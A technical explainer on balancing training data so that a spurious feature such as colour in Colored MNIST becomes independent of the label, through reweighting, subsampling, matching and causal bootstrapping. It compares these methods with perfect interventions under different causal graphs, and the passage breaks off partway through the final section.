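# Balancing a spurious feature against the label: subsampling and matching as an emulated intervention

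## Spurious features, causal graphs and perfect interventions

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "cow" to a photograph, after training on labelled examples. Training data often contain a spurious feature, which correlates with the label but has little to do with what the label means. For example, most photographs of cows show pasture, and most photographs of camels show sand. A classifier can then score well by recognising the landscape, but it will fail on a cow on a beach. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) mentions networks for recognising pneumonia that relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of signs of disease.

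Balancing is a family of remedies in which the practitioner drops or reweights training examples until the spurious feature is no longer associated with the label, then trains as usual. Li and Xie (2025) argue in *Feature Matching Intervention* that balancing the label against the output of an already trained classifier emulates an intervention, meaning an experiment in which someone sets the spurious feature directly. Judging that claim requires some vocabulary from causal inference and a test case simple enough to work out on paper.

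### Coloured digits

The usual test case is Colored MNIST. MNIST is a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, and Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned it into a two-class problem with a planted spurious feature. Their construction has three steps:

1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
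2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, the one the classifier has to predict.
3. Copy the final label, flip the copy with probability $p$, and colour the image red if the copy is 1 and green if it is 0.

The rate $p$ at which colour disagrees with the label is 0.1 in one training set, 0.2 in the other, and 0.9 in the test set. In training, then, red mostly means label 1. In the test it mostly means label 0. (Li and Xie swap the codes, so that the digits 0 to 4 have label 1 and green stands for 1, but the pictures come out the same.)

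Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss on the training data. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network this way, and it reached 87.4% accuracy on the training sets but only 17.1% on the test set, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. A network given the same images in grey reached 73.5% on the training sets and 73.0% on the test set.

The arithmetic behind the failure is short. Shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in all three sets, because of the label noise. Colour predicts it correctly 90% and 80% of the time in the two training sets. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the label is 1 for each combination of shape and colour:

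| Digit | Colour | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.2$ | $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 | red | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| 5 to 9 | green | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| 0 to 4 | red | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| 0 to 4 | green | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

When shape and colour conflict in the training sets, colour is more likely to match the label. The most accurate rule for either training set therefore follows colour and ignores shape, as long as $p$ is below 0.25, the rate of label noise. ERM fails here because it finds roughly this rule, not because of bad luck or weak optimisation. A pure colour detector would score 85% on average in training and 10% in the test, and the trained network scored higher on both. The extra training accuracy probably comes from memorised images, and the extra test accuracy suggests that shape had some influence on the answers.

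Some notation will help from here on. Write $Y$ for the label, $T$ for the true feature (digit shape) and $Z$ for the spurious feature (colour). The true feature is the part of the input whose relation to the label stays the same wherever one gathers the data: a digit from 5 to 9 has label 1 with probability 0.75 in every column of the table, once one averages over colour. The association of the spurious feature with the label can change, and the spurious feature does not cause the label. An environment $e$ is one setting in which data are gathered, with its own joint distribution of the input $X$ and the label. The risk of a classifier $f$ in that environment is its expected loss,

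$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)],$$

and if the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is just the error rate. The worst-case risk is the largest value of $R^e(f)$ over all the environments under consideration. The colour rule has risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, so its worst-case risk is 0.9. The shape rule has a risk of 0.25 everywhere. ERM on the training sets prefers colour, while anyone who minimises the worst-case risk prefers shape.

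The worst case depends on which environments one admits. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) point out in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that the problem is hopeless without any restriction, because for any classifier there is some environment whose labels are the exact opposite of its predictions. A causal model specifies which changes can happen.

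### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model consists of a list of assignments, one for each variable. Each assignment computes its variable from the variable's direct causes, or parents, and from a noise term that is independent of the other noise terms. Drawing an arrow from every parent to its child gives the causal graph, which must not contain a loop. Arjovsky and colleagues use an example with a cause $T$, a quantity $Y$ to predict, and an effect $Z$:

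$$T := N_T, \qquad Y := T + N_Y, \qquad Z := Y + N_Z.$$

The noise terms are Gaussian with mean zero. $N_T$ and $N_Y$ have variance $\sigma^2$, and $N_Z$ has variance 1. The best linear prediction of $Y$ from both inputs is $(T + \sigma^2 Z)/(1 + \sigma^2)$. With $\sigma^2 = 10$, the weight is 0.91 on the effect $Z$ and 0.09 on the cause $T$; with $\sigma^2 = 20$, the weights are 0.95 and 0.05. The best prediction from $T$ alone has a weight of 1 for any $\sigma^2$.

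An intervention replaces one or more of the assignments and leaves the rest as they were. The appendix of Li and Xie's paper, which follows a textbook by Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, distinguishes several kinds:

- An atomic intervention fixes the variable at a constant, as in $Z := 0$.
- A stochastic intervention draws the variable from a random source that is independent of everything else in the model, such as a coin toss.
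- An imperfect intervention changes the assignment but keeps the same direct causes, as in $Z := \tfrac{1}{2}Y + N_Z$.

Perfect interventions are either atomic or stochastic. Both kinds stop a variable's previous causes from affecting it, so every arrow into the variable disappears from the graph.

In the example, setting $Z := 0$ does not change $T$ or $Y$, since neither lies downstream of $Z$. But with $\sigma^2 = 10$, it raises the mean squared error of the predictor that uses both inputs from 0.91 to about 18.3, while the predictor that uses $T$ alone has an error of 10 before and after. Setting $Z$ far enough from zero would make the gap between the two errors arbitrarily large. This is why Arjovsky and colleagues say that only the causal rule has a finite worst-case risk when the set of environments contains every intervention that preserves the mean of $Y$ given its parents and keeps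 the noise in $Y$ within bounds.

Colored MNIST fits the same scheme. Moving $p$ from 0.1 to 0.9 changes how colour is assigned, but the label remains its cause, so this is an imperfect intervention. Setting $p = 0.5$ makes colour a coin toss independent of the label, which is a perfect, stochastic intervention. None of the three environments has $p = 0.5$. Balancing aims to make data gathered at 0.1 or 0.2 look as if they came from 0.5.

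Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, measured how an ordinary classifier performs under a perfect intervention. They used a binary variable $A$, a second variable $B$ that copies it, and a point in the plane whose position depends on both. The points form a windmill in which $A$ picks the blade and $B$ the distance from the centre. The position determines $A$ completely, but the boundary between the blades is curved and the boundary for $B$ is simpler. They trained a network on 39,600 ordinary points and 400 points for which a coin toss had set $B$. It predicted $A$ correctly for 99.97% of ordinary points and 58.56% of points with a random $B$. When they sampled the two kinds of data equally often during training, accuracy rose to 68.65% on the random-$B$ points and fell to 93.24% on the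 ordinary points. The network still relied on $B$ even with some interventional data in the training set.

### Three causal graphs

Whether balanced data resemble the result of an intervention depends on how the spurious feature became associated with the label. Li and Xie use what they call a causal latent graph, which has variables $T$, $Y$ and $Z$ and no hidden variables. $T$ is the only parent of $Y$, and $Z$ is not an ancestor of $Y$. The input is a function of $T$ and $Z$. If $Z$ and $Y$ are still associated, Reichenbach's common cause principle implies that either $Y$ causes $Z$ or a common cause affects both. This leaves two possible graphs, A and B below. Graph C falls outside Li and Xie's definition because it has a hidden common cause, $U$.

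- **Graph A:** $Z \leftarrow T \rightarrow Y$. The true feature causes both the label and the spurious feature.
- **Graph B:** $T \rightarrow Y \rightarrow Z$. The true feature causes the label, and the label causes the spurious feature.
- **Graph C:** $Z \leftarrow U \rightarrow Y$. A hidden variable causes the label and the spurious feature, and both of these shape the input.

The cow example roughly fits graph A. The animal determines the label an annotator writes down and, through farming habits, the kind of ground it stands on. Once we know the animal, the background tells us nothing more about the label. Ahuja and colleagues call features like the animal's shape "fully informative", and they say in their 2021 paper that most human-labelled datasets are of this kind.

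Colored MNIST belongs in graph B. Its colours depend on the final label, including the noise, so colour carries information about whether the label was flipped that shape does not. In the table, a digit from 5 to 9 at $p = 0.1$ has label 1 with probability 0.96 if the image is red and 0.25 if it is green. Ahuja and colleagues call shape "partially informative" in such a case. Their definition requires only that, in some environment, the input contains information about the label beyond the true feature, which can also happen outside graph B. They mention blurred photographs, where annotators rely on the background to decide what they are looking at. The background then influences the label, which neither graph A nor graph B allows.

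ERM can also fail for different reasons in the two graphs. In graph B, the spurious feature improves accuracy on the training distribution, so even a learner with unlimited data will use it. In graph A it does not, and a learner with unlimited data and an unlimited choice of models could ignore it. But a rule that uses the spurious feature may have the same training error as one that doesn't. Ahuja and colleagues give a toy case in which $Y$ equals a binary $T$, and $Z$ usually agrees with $T$. Every linear rule that puts more weight on $T$ than on $Z$ makes no training errors, and nothing in the data favours the rule that puts no weight on $Z$. The rule learned depends on the learning algorithm, and Ye and colleagues note that ERM tends to favour whichever feature is easier to learn.

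The chest X-ray example fits graph C if one hospital treats more pneumonia patients than another and also uses a different metal token. The hospital then affects both the disease and the token, and both leave traces in the image. Here the label comes before the image, and the true feature is whatever trace the disease leaves in the lungs, so the arrow between $T$ and $Y$ points from label to feature. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, study a similar graph in which a hidden variable links the background to the label, but shape still causes the label. They built a version of Colored MNIST for this graph and others for different causal graphs.

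In all three graphs, a perfect intervention on $Z$ removes the arrow into $Z$, makes $Z$ independent of the label and the true feature, and leaves the joint distribution of $T$ and $Y$ unchanged. Any substitute for an intervention must have the same effects, and the need to preserve the joint distribution of $T$ and $Y$ is easy to overlook.

Not everyone would draw the arrows this way. Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, consider labels that annotators assign by looking at images, so in their model the pixels cause the label. A feature such as grass is a function of the pixels and has no node of its own in the graph. Intervening on it means changing the pixels so that grass appears while the rest of the image's design stays fixed. Formally, grass is then an ancestor of the label, which Li and Xie exclude by definition. Arjovsky and colleagues leave the matter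 open in a dialogue between two students at the end of their paper. One student reports the view that digit recognition runs from label to image, since the writer had a digit in mind before drawing it; the other replies that annotators look at the image first. The direction is clearer for an X-ray whose label comes from a biopsy, because the label does not come from the image.

### Identifying hidden causes

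Li and Xie present their method as a contribution to causal representation learning, the study of how to recover variables like $T$ and $Z$ from raw inputs. The field's central notion is identifiability. A model is identifiable if no other model could have produced the same data, except models that differ only in harmless ways, such as the names or scales of their variables.

Observational data, which come from watching a system without interfering, are generally not enough to identify the hidden variables behind it. Suppose an encoder turns images into two numbers, shape and colour, and a decoder turns the numbers back into images. If we scramble the two numbers with any invertible function and have the decoder undo the scrambling first, the new pair reconstructs every image just as well, yet each new number may be a mixture of shape and colour. The overview *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative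 Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) states that the causal graph among the hidden variables also cannot, in general, be inferred from observational data alone.

Data from interventions can identify hidden variables that observational data alone leave ambiguous. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the decoder is a polynomial, that no two settings of the hidden variables give the same input, and that the hidden variables can vary in every direction. Under these assumptions, reconstruction alone identifies the hidden variables up to an affine map, so each number that the encoder produces is a weighted sum of the true variables plus a constant. Suppose we also have data in which an atomic intervention has fixed one hidden variable, and we require one of the encoder's numbers to stay constant on those data. That number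 cannot put any weight on the other variables, because it would then change when they do. It therefore depends only on the fixed variable, which is identified up to shift and scale. The result is weaker for perfect interventions that do not hold the variable constant, since a recovered variable may still be a mixture of a few of the true ones.

*Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) allows a very general decoder but requires the hidden variables to follow a linear model with Gaussian noise. If the data include a perfect intervention on every hidden variable, the whole model is identifiable up to the order and scale of the variables, even when it is unknown which intervention targeted which variable. With imperfect interventions, only which variables are ancestors of which can be identified, and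 if some variables have no intervention, the model is not identifiable. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) gives an identifiability result for two hidden causes, also using one perfect stochastic intervention on each.

These theorems explain why someone without experimental data would want to imitate a perfect intervention, but they give Li and Xie's method only limited support. Buchholz and colleagues' result requires an intervention on every hidden variable, while Li and Xie imitate one on $Z$ only. Li and Xie also want a classifier that works, and they say they are not concerned with whether the features behind it are identifiable. Identifiability also does not settle every causal question. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) constructs a case in which the data identify a model up to order and scale,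 but the model still misdescribes what the interventions do.

The theorem about fixed variables in the paper by Ahuja and colleagues on interventional data is directly relevant to balancing because it also covers data selected without an experiment, such as images with a certain background colour. The proof requires one variable to stay fixed while the others vary, and it doesn't matter whether an experimenter fixes that variable or a filter does. But it matters a lot for training a classifier. Selecting the red images of Colored MNIST at $p = 0.1$ gives a set in which about 90% of the labels are 1, whereas painting every image red would leave the labels about evenly split.

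### Matching in statistics

Li and Xie borrow matching, a technique older than research on spurious features in machine learning. Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, traces work on matching back to the 1970s and describes its aim as replicating a randomised experiment as closely as possible, by finding treated and untreated groups with similar covariates (background characteristics such as age or the severity of an illness).

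In an invented example, doctors give a drug to 200 patients, 160 severely ill and 40 mildly ill. Another 200 patients, 40 severely ill and 160 mildly ill, don't get the drug. Among the severely ill, 50% recover with the drug and 40% without it. Among the mildly ill, 90% recover with it and 80% without it. The drug raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points in both groups. Yet the overall recovery rate is 58% with the drug and 72% without it, because the doctors gave it mainly to severely ill patients.

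Matching pairs each treated patient with an untreated patient of the same severity and drops everyone without a partner. This discards 240 of the 400 patients and leaves 40 severe and 40 mild cases in each group. The recovery rates are now 70% and 60%, so the ten-point difference reappears. Matching requires both treated and untreated patients at every level of severity, a condition called overlap. It balances only the covariates used for matching, whereas a randomised trial would also balance the unmeasured ones, apart from chance.

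With many covariates, exact matches become rare. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The Central Role of the Propensity Score in Observational Studies for Causal Effects*, showed that one can instead match on a balancing score, a function of the covariates such that, among patients with the same score, the covariates are independent of treatment. The propensity score, the probability of treatment given the covariates, is a balancing score. Among patients who all have a 30% chance of treatment, also knowing their age or severity does not change the 30%. The propensity score is also the coarsest balancing score. Any other balancing score must determine the probability of treatment, because otherwise the covariates would still help to predict treatment among patients with the same score.

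In classification, the label takes the place of the treatment and the spurious feature takes the place of the covariates. Matching then means choosing images that have different labels but the same colour, and the probability of the label given $Z$ is the coarsest balancing score. In medicine, matching imitates the random assignment of the treatment, which is a perfect intervention on the treatment and leaves the covariates unchanged. The exact counterpart in classification would be an intervention on the label, whereas Li and Xie claim to emulate an intervention on the spurious feature. Because independence is symmetric, $Y$ and $Z$ look equally unrelated in either case. But the two interventions can have different effects on the true feature, and those effects depend on which of the three graphs produced the data.

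## Balancing a labelled feature by weights, subsamples or matched examples

Balancing is easiest when the training data include $Z$ for every example, such as the colour of each digit or the hospital where each X-ray was taken. The practitioner can then count how often each label occurs with each value of $Z$ and correct the proportions.

### The balanced distribution

Let $P$ be the training distribution, from which the data came. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, define the balanced distribution $Q$ as

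$$Q(X,Y,Z) = P(X,Y,Z)\,\frac{P(Y)\,P(Z)}{P(Y,Z)}.$$

Each combination of label and feature gets a weight equal to its expected frequency if the two were unrelated, divided by its actual frequency. Combinations that are too common get a weight below 1, and those that are too rare get a weight above 1.

Since $P(X,Y,Z) = P(X \mid Y,Z)\,P(Y,Z)$, the denominator cancels:

$$Q(X,Y,Z) = P(X \mid Y,Z)\,P(Y)\,P(Z).$$

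Summing over $X$ gives $Q(Y,Z) = P(Y)\,P(Z)$, so the label and the feature are independent under $Q$, and each keeps the distribution it had under $P$. Dividing by $Q(Y,Z)$ gives $Q(X \mid Y,Z) = P(X \mid Y,Z)$. Balancing therefore changes how common green digits with label 1 are, but not what they look like. The causal graph determines whether $Q$ is also the distribution that a perfect intervention on $Z$ would produce.

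Take 1,000 digits from Colored MNIST at $p = 0.1$, with 500 of each label:

| Label | Colour | Digits | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | 450 | 0.556 | 250 |
| 1 | green | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| 0 | red | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| 0 | green | 450 | 0.556 | 250 |

Half the digits have label 1 and half are red, so each cell would hold a quarter of the data if colour and label were unrelated. Each digit's weight is that quarter divided by its cell's actual share, which gives $0.25/0.45 = 0.556$ in the matching cells and $0.25/0.05 = 5$ in the others. Before weighting, colour predicts the label for 900 of the 1,000 digits, or 90%. After weighting, the matching cells have half of the total weight, so colour is right 50% of the time.

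Shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time both before and after reweighting. Colour in this dataset depends only on the final label, so about three quarters of the digits in every cell have a shape that agrees with their label, and reweighting the cells cannot change the average. Under $Q$, a digit from 5 to 9 has label 1 with probability 0.75 whether it is red or green. Before reweighting, the probabilities were 0.96 for red and 0.25 for green. The most accurate rule under $Q$ therefore uses shape alone.

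### Four ways of reaching it

Schrouff and colleagues list four ways of getting from $P$ to $Q$.

Subsampling keeps all the digits in the small cells and a random 50 of the 450 in each large cell, leaving 200 of the 1,000 digits. The probability of keeping a digit is proportional to its weight in the formula, and is 1 for the rare digits and 1/9 for the common ones.

Upsampling instead includes each rare digit nine times. The training set grows to 1,800 rows but still has only 1,000 different images.

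Resampling by weight draws a new set of 1,000 images with replacement, and each digit's chance of being drawn is proportional to its weight. Each rare digit appears five times on average. More than half of the common digits never appear, so a typical new set has about 480 different images.

The fourth way leaves the data alone and multiplies each example's loss by its weight. Training then minimises

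$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell(f(x_i), y_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{P(y_i)\,P(z_i)}{P(y_i,z_i)}.$$

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, prove that this weighted risk is an unbiased estimate of the risk under the balanced distribution. Since $w$ times $P$ is $Q$, averaging the weighted loss over $P$ is the same as averaging the plain loss over $Q$. They also warn that the estimate has high variance, so they add a training penalty that pushes the network's internal representation towards the same distribution for both values of $Z$.

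People often balance by giving every cell the same number of examples. This matches the formula for $Q$ only when the two labels are equally common and the two values of $Z$ are too. If 80% of the labels were 0, equal cells would cut that share to 50%, whereas the formula would leave it at 80%. The label and the feature are independent either way, but the choice matters if someone wants to read the classifier's outputs as probabilities, because those depend on how common each label was in training. *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* (Wang, Saxon and colleagues, 2022) defines a balanced distribution as one with equally common classes and leaves the distribution of $Z$ open.

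The price of weighting is easiest to express as an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{900 \times 0.556^2 + 100 \times 5^2} \approx 360.$$

An estimate of the shape rule's error rate from the 1,000 weighted digits is about as noisy as a plain average over 360 digits. Its standard error is 2.3 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for the subsample of 200 and 1.4 for 1,000 digits that need no weights. The rare cells cause nearly all of the loss of precision. Even with a million digits in each of the large cells, the effective sample size would stay just under 400, so adding digits to those cells hardly helps. Finding more green digits with label 1 and red digits with label 0 would help. These figures apply to evaluating a fixed rule, and the training of a neural network can respond differently to weights and to discarded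 examples.

Schrouff and colleagues tested balancing on a similar task. They replaced the top of each MNIST image with red or blue noise, made the colour a strong clue to the label, and trained networks to tell small digits from large ones. These networks reached 93.7% accuracy on data of the same kind, but 71.7% on data where the colour was unrelated to the label and 38.0% on the worst combination of label and colour. Networks trained on balanced data reached 88.0% on the data with unrelated colour and 83.6% on the worst combination. The researchers also tried to predict the colour from each network's last hidden layer. Their accuracy was 99.6% for the original networks and 48.6%, no better than guessing, for the networks trained on balanced data.

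### Why balancing the classes alone is not enough

A common, simpler practice is to equalise only the labels or only the values of $Z$. The 1,000 digits already have 500 of each label and 500 of each colour, yet colour still predicts the label 90% of the time.

Weights that depend only on the label cannot balance the feature, because they multiply every example with the same label by the same number. The proportion of red stays at 90% among the digits with label 1 and at 10% among those with label 0. Because $P(Z \mid Y)$ does not change, $Z$ remains dependent on $Y$. Similarly, weights that depend only on $Z$ do not change $P(Y \mid Z)$.

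Balancing the classes can even unbalance the feature. Schrouff and colleagues give an example that works out as follows for 1,000 digits. All 250 digits with label 1 are red, and so are 250 of the 750 digits with label 0. Red and green are therefore equally common. Cutting the digits with label 0 down to a random 250 leaves about 83 red ones and 167 green ones, and now two thirds of the data are red. (The paper gives one third at one point, but its derivation implies two thirds.)

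They also compared the two kinds of balancing on Amazon reviews, where a language model had to predict whether readers had found a review helpful. They added a spurious feature by attaching one of two meaningless endings to common words such as "the" and "my". A model trained with balanced classes was right 55.8% of the time when the endings were unrelated to the label, and 9.2% of the time on the worst combination of label and ending. Balancing label and ending jointly raised these figures to 58.3% and 39.9%. The second model depends much less on the endings, but 40% accuracy on a yes-or-no question is still poor.

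### Overlap

In the example with 250 red digits for label 1, there are no green digits with that label. The weight for the missing cell would be $0.25 \times 0.5$ divided by zero. Subsampling every cell to the size of the smallest would leave no data, and there is no green image with that label to copy.

The overlap condition rules this out. Makar and colleagues write it as $P(Z)\,P(Y) \ll P(Z,Y)$, which means that any combination with probability zero under $P$ would also have probability zero if $Y$ and $Z$ were independent. So if every label and every value of $Z$ occurs, every combination of them must occur too.

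If a cell is empty, the practitioner has to find or create the missing images, or discard part of the data. Here one could train on only the 500 red digits, 250 of each label. Colour never varies in that set, so it cannot predict the label. But the set contains no green digits, so training would not determine how the classifier treats them.

Even when the distribution satisfies overlap, a sample can miss a combination by chance. A combination with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is missing from about 37% of samples of 1,000. Nearly empty cells also cause trouble. With 5 digits in each rare cell and 495 in each common one, the rare digits each get a weight of 50, and the effective sample size falls from 360 to about 40. A few mislabelled images among the ten rare digits could then have a large effect on the result.

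### Matching on a score or on a yes/no summary

Counting cells stops being practical when $Z$ has many values, such as a continuous shade or a combination of camera, hospital and year. Most cells would then hold one example or none. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the weight by $P(Z)$ shows a way out:

$$\frac{P(Y)\,P(Z)}{P(Y,Z)} = \frac{P(Y)}{P(Y \mid Z)}.$$

The weight depends on $Z$ only through the propensity score $P(Y \mid Z)$, so two shades with the same probability of label 1 can share a cell.

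Matching uses the same fact. Let $b(Z)$ be a balancing score, and pair each example with one that has the other label and the same score. Within the pairs, each label makes up half of the data at every value of the score. The pairing looked only at labels and scores, so among examples with the same score, $Z$ still says nothing about the label. Hence

$$Q(Y=1 \mid Z) = Q(Y=1 \mid b(Z)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

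for every value of $Z$, and the label is independent of all of $Z$, not just of the score.

Wang and colleagues extend Rosenbaum and Rubin's result to any number of labels. In their version, a function of $Z$ is a balancing score if and only if one can compute the propensity score from it. A rounded or thresholded propensity score is usually not a balancing score. For example, a threshold of 0.5 assigns the same value to a shade whose probability of label 1 is 0.96 and a shade whose probability is 0.84.

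To see the damage, suppose red and green in the running example each come in two shades, with the total for each colour unchanged.

| Shade | All 1,000 digits (label 1 / label 0) | Balanced on red or green | Matched on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dark red | 240 / 10 | 27 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| light red | 210 / 40 | 23 / 40 | 40 / 40 |
| light green | 40 / 210 | 40 / 23 | 40 / 40 |
| dark green | 10 / 240 | 10 / 27 | 10 / 10 |

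Balancing on red or green keeps 50 digits per cell, 200 in all, so each colour has as many digits with label 1 as with label 0. But dark red still goes with label 1, and light red now goes with label 0, the reverse of before. A rule that uses only the shade is right for 67% of the balanced digits. Matching on the score also keeps 200 digits, and the shade rule is then right for 50% of them. The problem does not arise with only two colours and no shades, because red or green is then all there is to know about $Z$. Li and Xie balance the label against a network's predicted label, which is a yes/no summary.

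Matching in pairs also changes how common the shades are. Dark red and dark green made up half of the original digits but only a fifth of the matched ones. Weights would keep them at half, but each dark red digit with label 0 would need a weight of 12.5.

In their own algorithm, Wang and colleagues first train a model that infers $Z$ from several environments. They then build each training batch by taking an ordinary example and adding partners with different labels and the closest available scores. With ten classes, full balance requires nine partners for each example. If one label has a probability of 90% at some value of $Z$ and every match is exact, one partner per example lowers that probability to 46%, four lower it to 19%, and nine lower it to 10%. Real matches are rarely exact, and they get worse as more partners are added, so Wang and colleagues treat the number of partners as a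 trade-off.

### Causal bootstrapping

The formula for $Q$ does not refer to causes, but *Causal bootstrapping* (Little and Badawy, 2020) derives the weights from a causal graph. An ordinary bootstrap draws examples from a dataset with replacement, each with equal probability. Causal bootstrapping uses unequal probabilities that make the new data look like samples from $P(x \mid do(y))$, the distribution of images that would result from an intervention setting the label to $y$.

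Their first graph has a measured variable $C$, such as the hospital, that affects both the label and the image, while the label also affects the image. The standard back-door formula for this case is

$$P(x \mid do(y)) = \sum_c P(x \mid y, c)\,P(c).$$

To produce an example with label $y$, the algorithm picks an existing image with that label, with probability proportional to $1/P(y \mid c_i)$, where $c_i$ is the image's value of $C$. If $C$ were colour in the running example, a red digit with label 1 would get a weight of $1/0.9$ and a green one $1/0.1$, the same one-to-nine ratio as before. If the new data also keep the old proportion of labels, they follow $Q$ with $C$ in place of $Z$, so for this graph causal bootstrapping amounts to resampling by weight.

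Little and Badawy point out that their weights reproduce inverse probability weighting, an established method in medical statistics. In the earlier drug example, this method gives the same recovery rates as matching but keeps every patient.

The graph becomes important when nobody has measured the common cause. Call it $U$. There is still a solution if the label affects the image only through a recorded variable $M$, a mediator, as when a disease affects a scan only through a visible lesion. This front-door approach has three conditions. Every causal path from label to image must run through $M$; nothing may confound the label and $M$; and any confounding between $M$ and the image must pass through the label. Then

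$$P(x \mid do(y)) = \sum_m P(m \mid y) \sum_{y'} P(x \mid y', m)\,P(y').$$

Rewriting $P(x \mid y', m)\,P(y')$ as $P(x, y', m)/P(m \mid y')$ turns this into a weighted average over the observed data, in which image $i$ has the weight $P(m_i \mid y)/P(m_i \mid y_i)$. An image may now appear in the new dataset with a label it did not have in the old one.

Little and Badawy tried this on MNIST images of the digits 2 and 6 with a background brightness that went with the label. In the front-door version, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the brightness, and the mediator decided which digit to draw. The drawn digit agreed with the label 95% of the time. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, had these accuracies:

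| Setting | Training data | Test: brightness goes with the label | Test: brightness unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| common cause measured | original | 96% | 58% |
| common cause measured | resampled | 97% | 93% |
| common cause hidden, mediator recorded | original | 94% | 52% |
| common cause hidden, mediator recorded | resampled | 94% | 86% |

In the front-door setting, a model that read every digit correctly would score only 95%, so 86% is 9 points below the maximum. The gain was smaller on recordings of people with and without Parkinson's disease from laboratories in the United States, Turkey and Spain. Little and Badawy exaggerated the differences in how many patients each laboratory contributed. An ordinary random forest scored 90% when the laboratory predicted the diagnosis and 57% when it did not, while one trained on resampled data scored 73% and 69%.

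Front-door weights can be very uneven. For example, a dataset might have 1,000 images, half with each label, and a mediator that agrees with the label 95% of the time. To simulate label 1, the formula gives a weight of 19 to each of the roughly 25 images that have label 0 but the mediator value typical of label 1. Those 25 images get almost half of the total weight, and the effective sample size is about 105. The resampled data therefore contain many copies of a few images. Little and Badawy also warn that copies of one image can end up in both the training and the test data, which makes the results look better than they are.

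In *Mechanism Learning*, Mao and Little (2025) reduce the copying by fitting a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped clusters, to the weighted images for each label and drawing new images from it. On the brightness task with a hidden common cause, they tested a nearest-neighbour classifier on images whose brightness was unrelated to the label. It classified 75.6% correctly after ordinary training, 93.1% after causal bootstrapping and 94.1% after training on images drawn from the mixture.

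Mao and Little's evidence from real data is weaker. The task was to detect bleeding in the brain on CT scans, with the outline of the bleeding as the mediator. They had no scans free of confounding, so they generated a test set from their own mixture model, which favours their method. Their method had the best F1 score on this set (0.98, against 0.90 for causal bootstrapping and 0.84 for ordinary training). On the actual scans, ordinary training did best, with 0.94 against 0.92 for the mixture, though a classifier that exploits confounding would also do well there. It is also doubtful that the outlines meet the front-door conditions, since radiologists drew them by looking at the scans.

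Other causal graphs need different weights. In *Pulling Up by the Causal Bootstraps*, Gowda, Zhang and colleagues (2021) derived weights for three more ways of collecting medical data and used them with deep networks. Plain upsampling handles the three of their five settings in which the confounder is recorded. It removes part of the confounding when only some confounders are recorded, and it does not apply when none are. Causal bootstrapping covers all five settings, but it requires a mediator in the two with missing confounders. *Score-Based Methods for Selecting Direct Causes in Reweighted Distributions* (2026) offers a heuristic for deriving simple weights from a graph but leaves a general algorithm as an open problem.

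For some causal graphs, no valid weights exist. Chen, Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding*, consider coloured digits in which a hidden variable influences both the digit and the background colour, and no mediator is recorded. Different causal models then fit the images equally well but predict different effects on the colour from intervening on the digit. Their "causal bootstrap", which shares only its name with Little and Badawy's, generates a range of such models instead of choosing one.

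## When balanced data match the data an intervention would produce

Balancing makes colour independent of the label. A perfect intervention on colour would also make it independent of the true feature and preserve the joint distribution of the label and the true feature, but balancing guarantees neither. Li and Xie observe that the label is independent of the first model's prediction in their subsample, as it would be under an intervention, and call the subsample "equivalent to an interventional distribution". This independence alone does not establish the equivalence. Balancing produces the other two effects for some causal graphs and not for others, even when every image comes with a correct record of its colour, as this section assumes.

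### One condition for all three graphs

In graphs A, B and C, the true feature $T$ and the spurious feature $Z$ produce the image in the same way before and after balancing. It is therefore enough to compare the joint distributions of $T$, $Y$ and $Z$. Suppose an experimenter sets $Z$ at random, with the frequencies it had in the training data. The intervened distribution is then

$$P_{do(Z)}(T,Y,Z) = P(T,Y)\,P(Z) = P(T \mid Y)\,P(Y)\,P(Z).$$

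Balancing leaves the examples within each combination of label and colour as they were, so

$$Q(T,Y,Z) = P(T \mid Y,Z)\,P(Y)\,P(Z).$$

The two expressions differ only in the first factor. They are equal exactly when $P(T \mid Y,Z) = P(T \mid Y)$, which means that among examples with the same label, the true feature is independent of the spurious one.

Graph B ($T \rightarrow Y \rightarrow Z$) meets this condition, since digits with the same label are equally likely to be red whatever their shape. The balancing weight can also be written as $P(Z)/P(Z \mid Y)$, which is the form needed to imitate an intervention on $Z$. Mazaheri, Jain and colleagues (2023) explain in *Omitted Labels Induce Nontransitive Paradoxes in Causality*, using medical treatments, that one weights each case by the inverse of the probability of the variable taking its actual value given the variable's causes. In graph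 B, the label is the only cause of colour, so this probability is $P(Z \mid Y)$.

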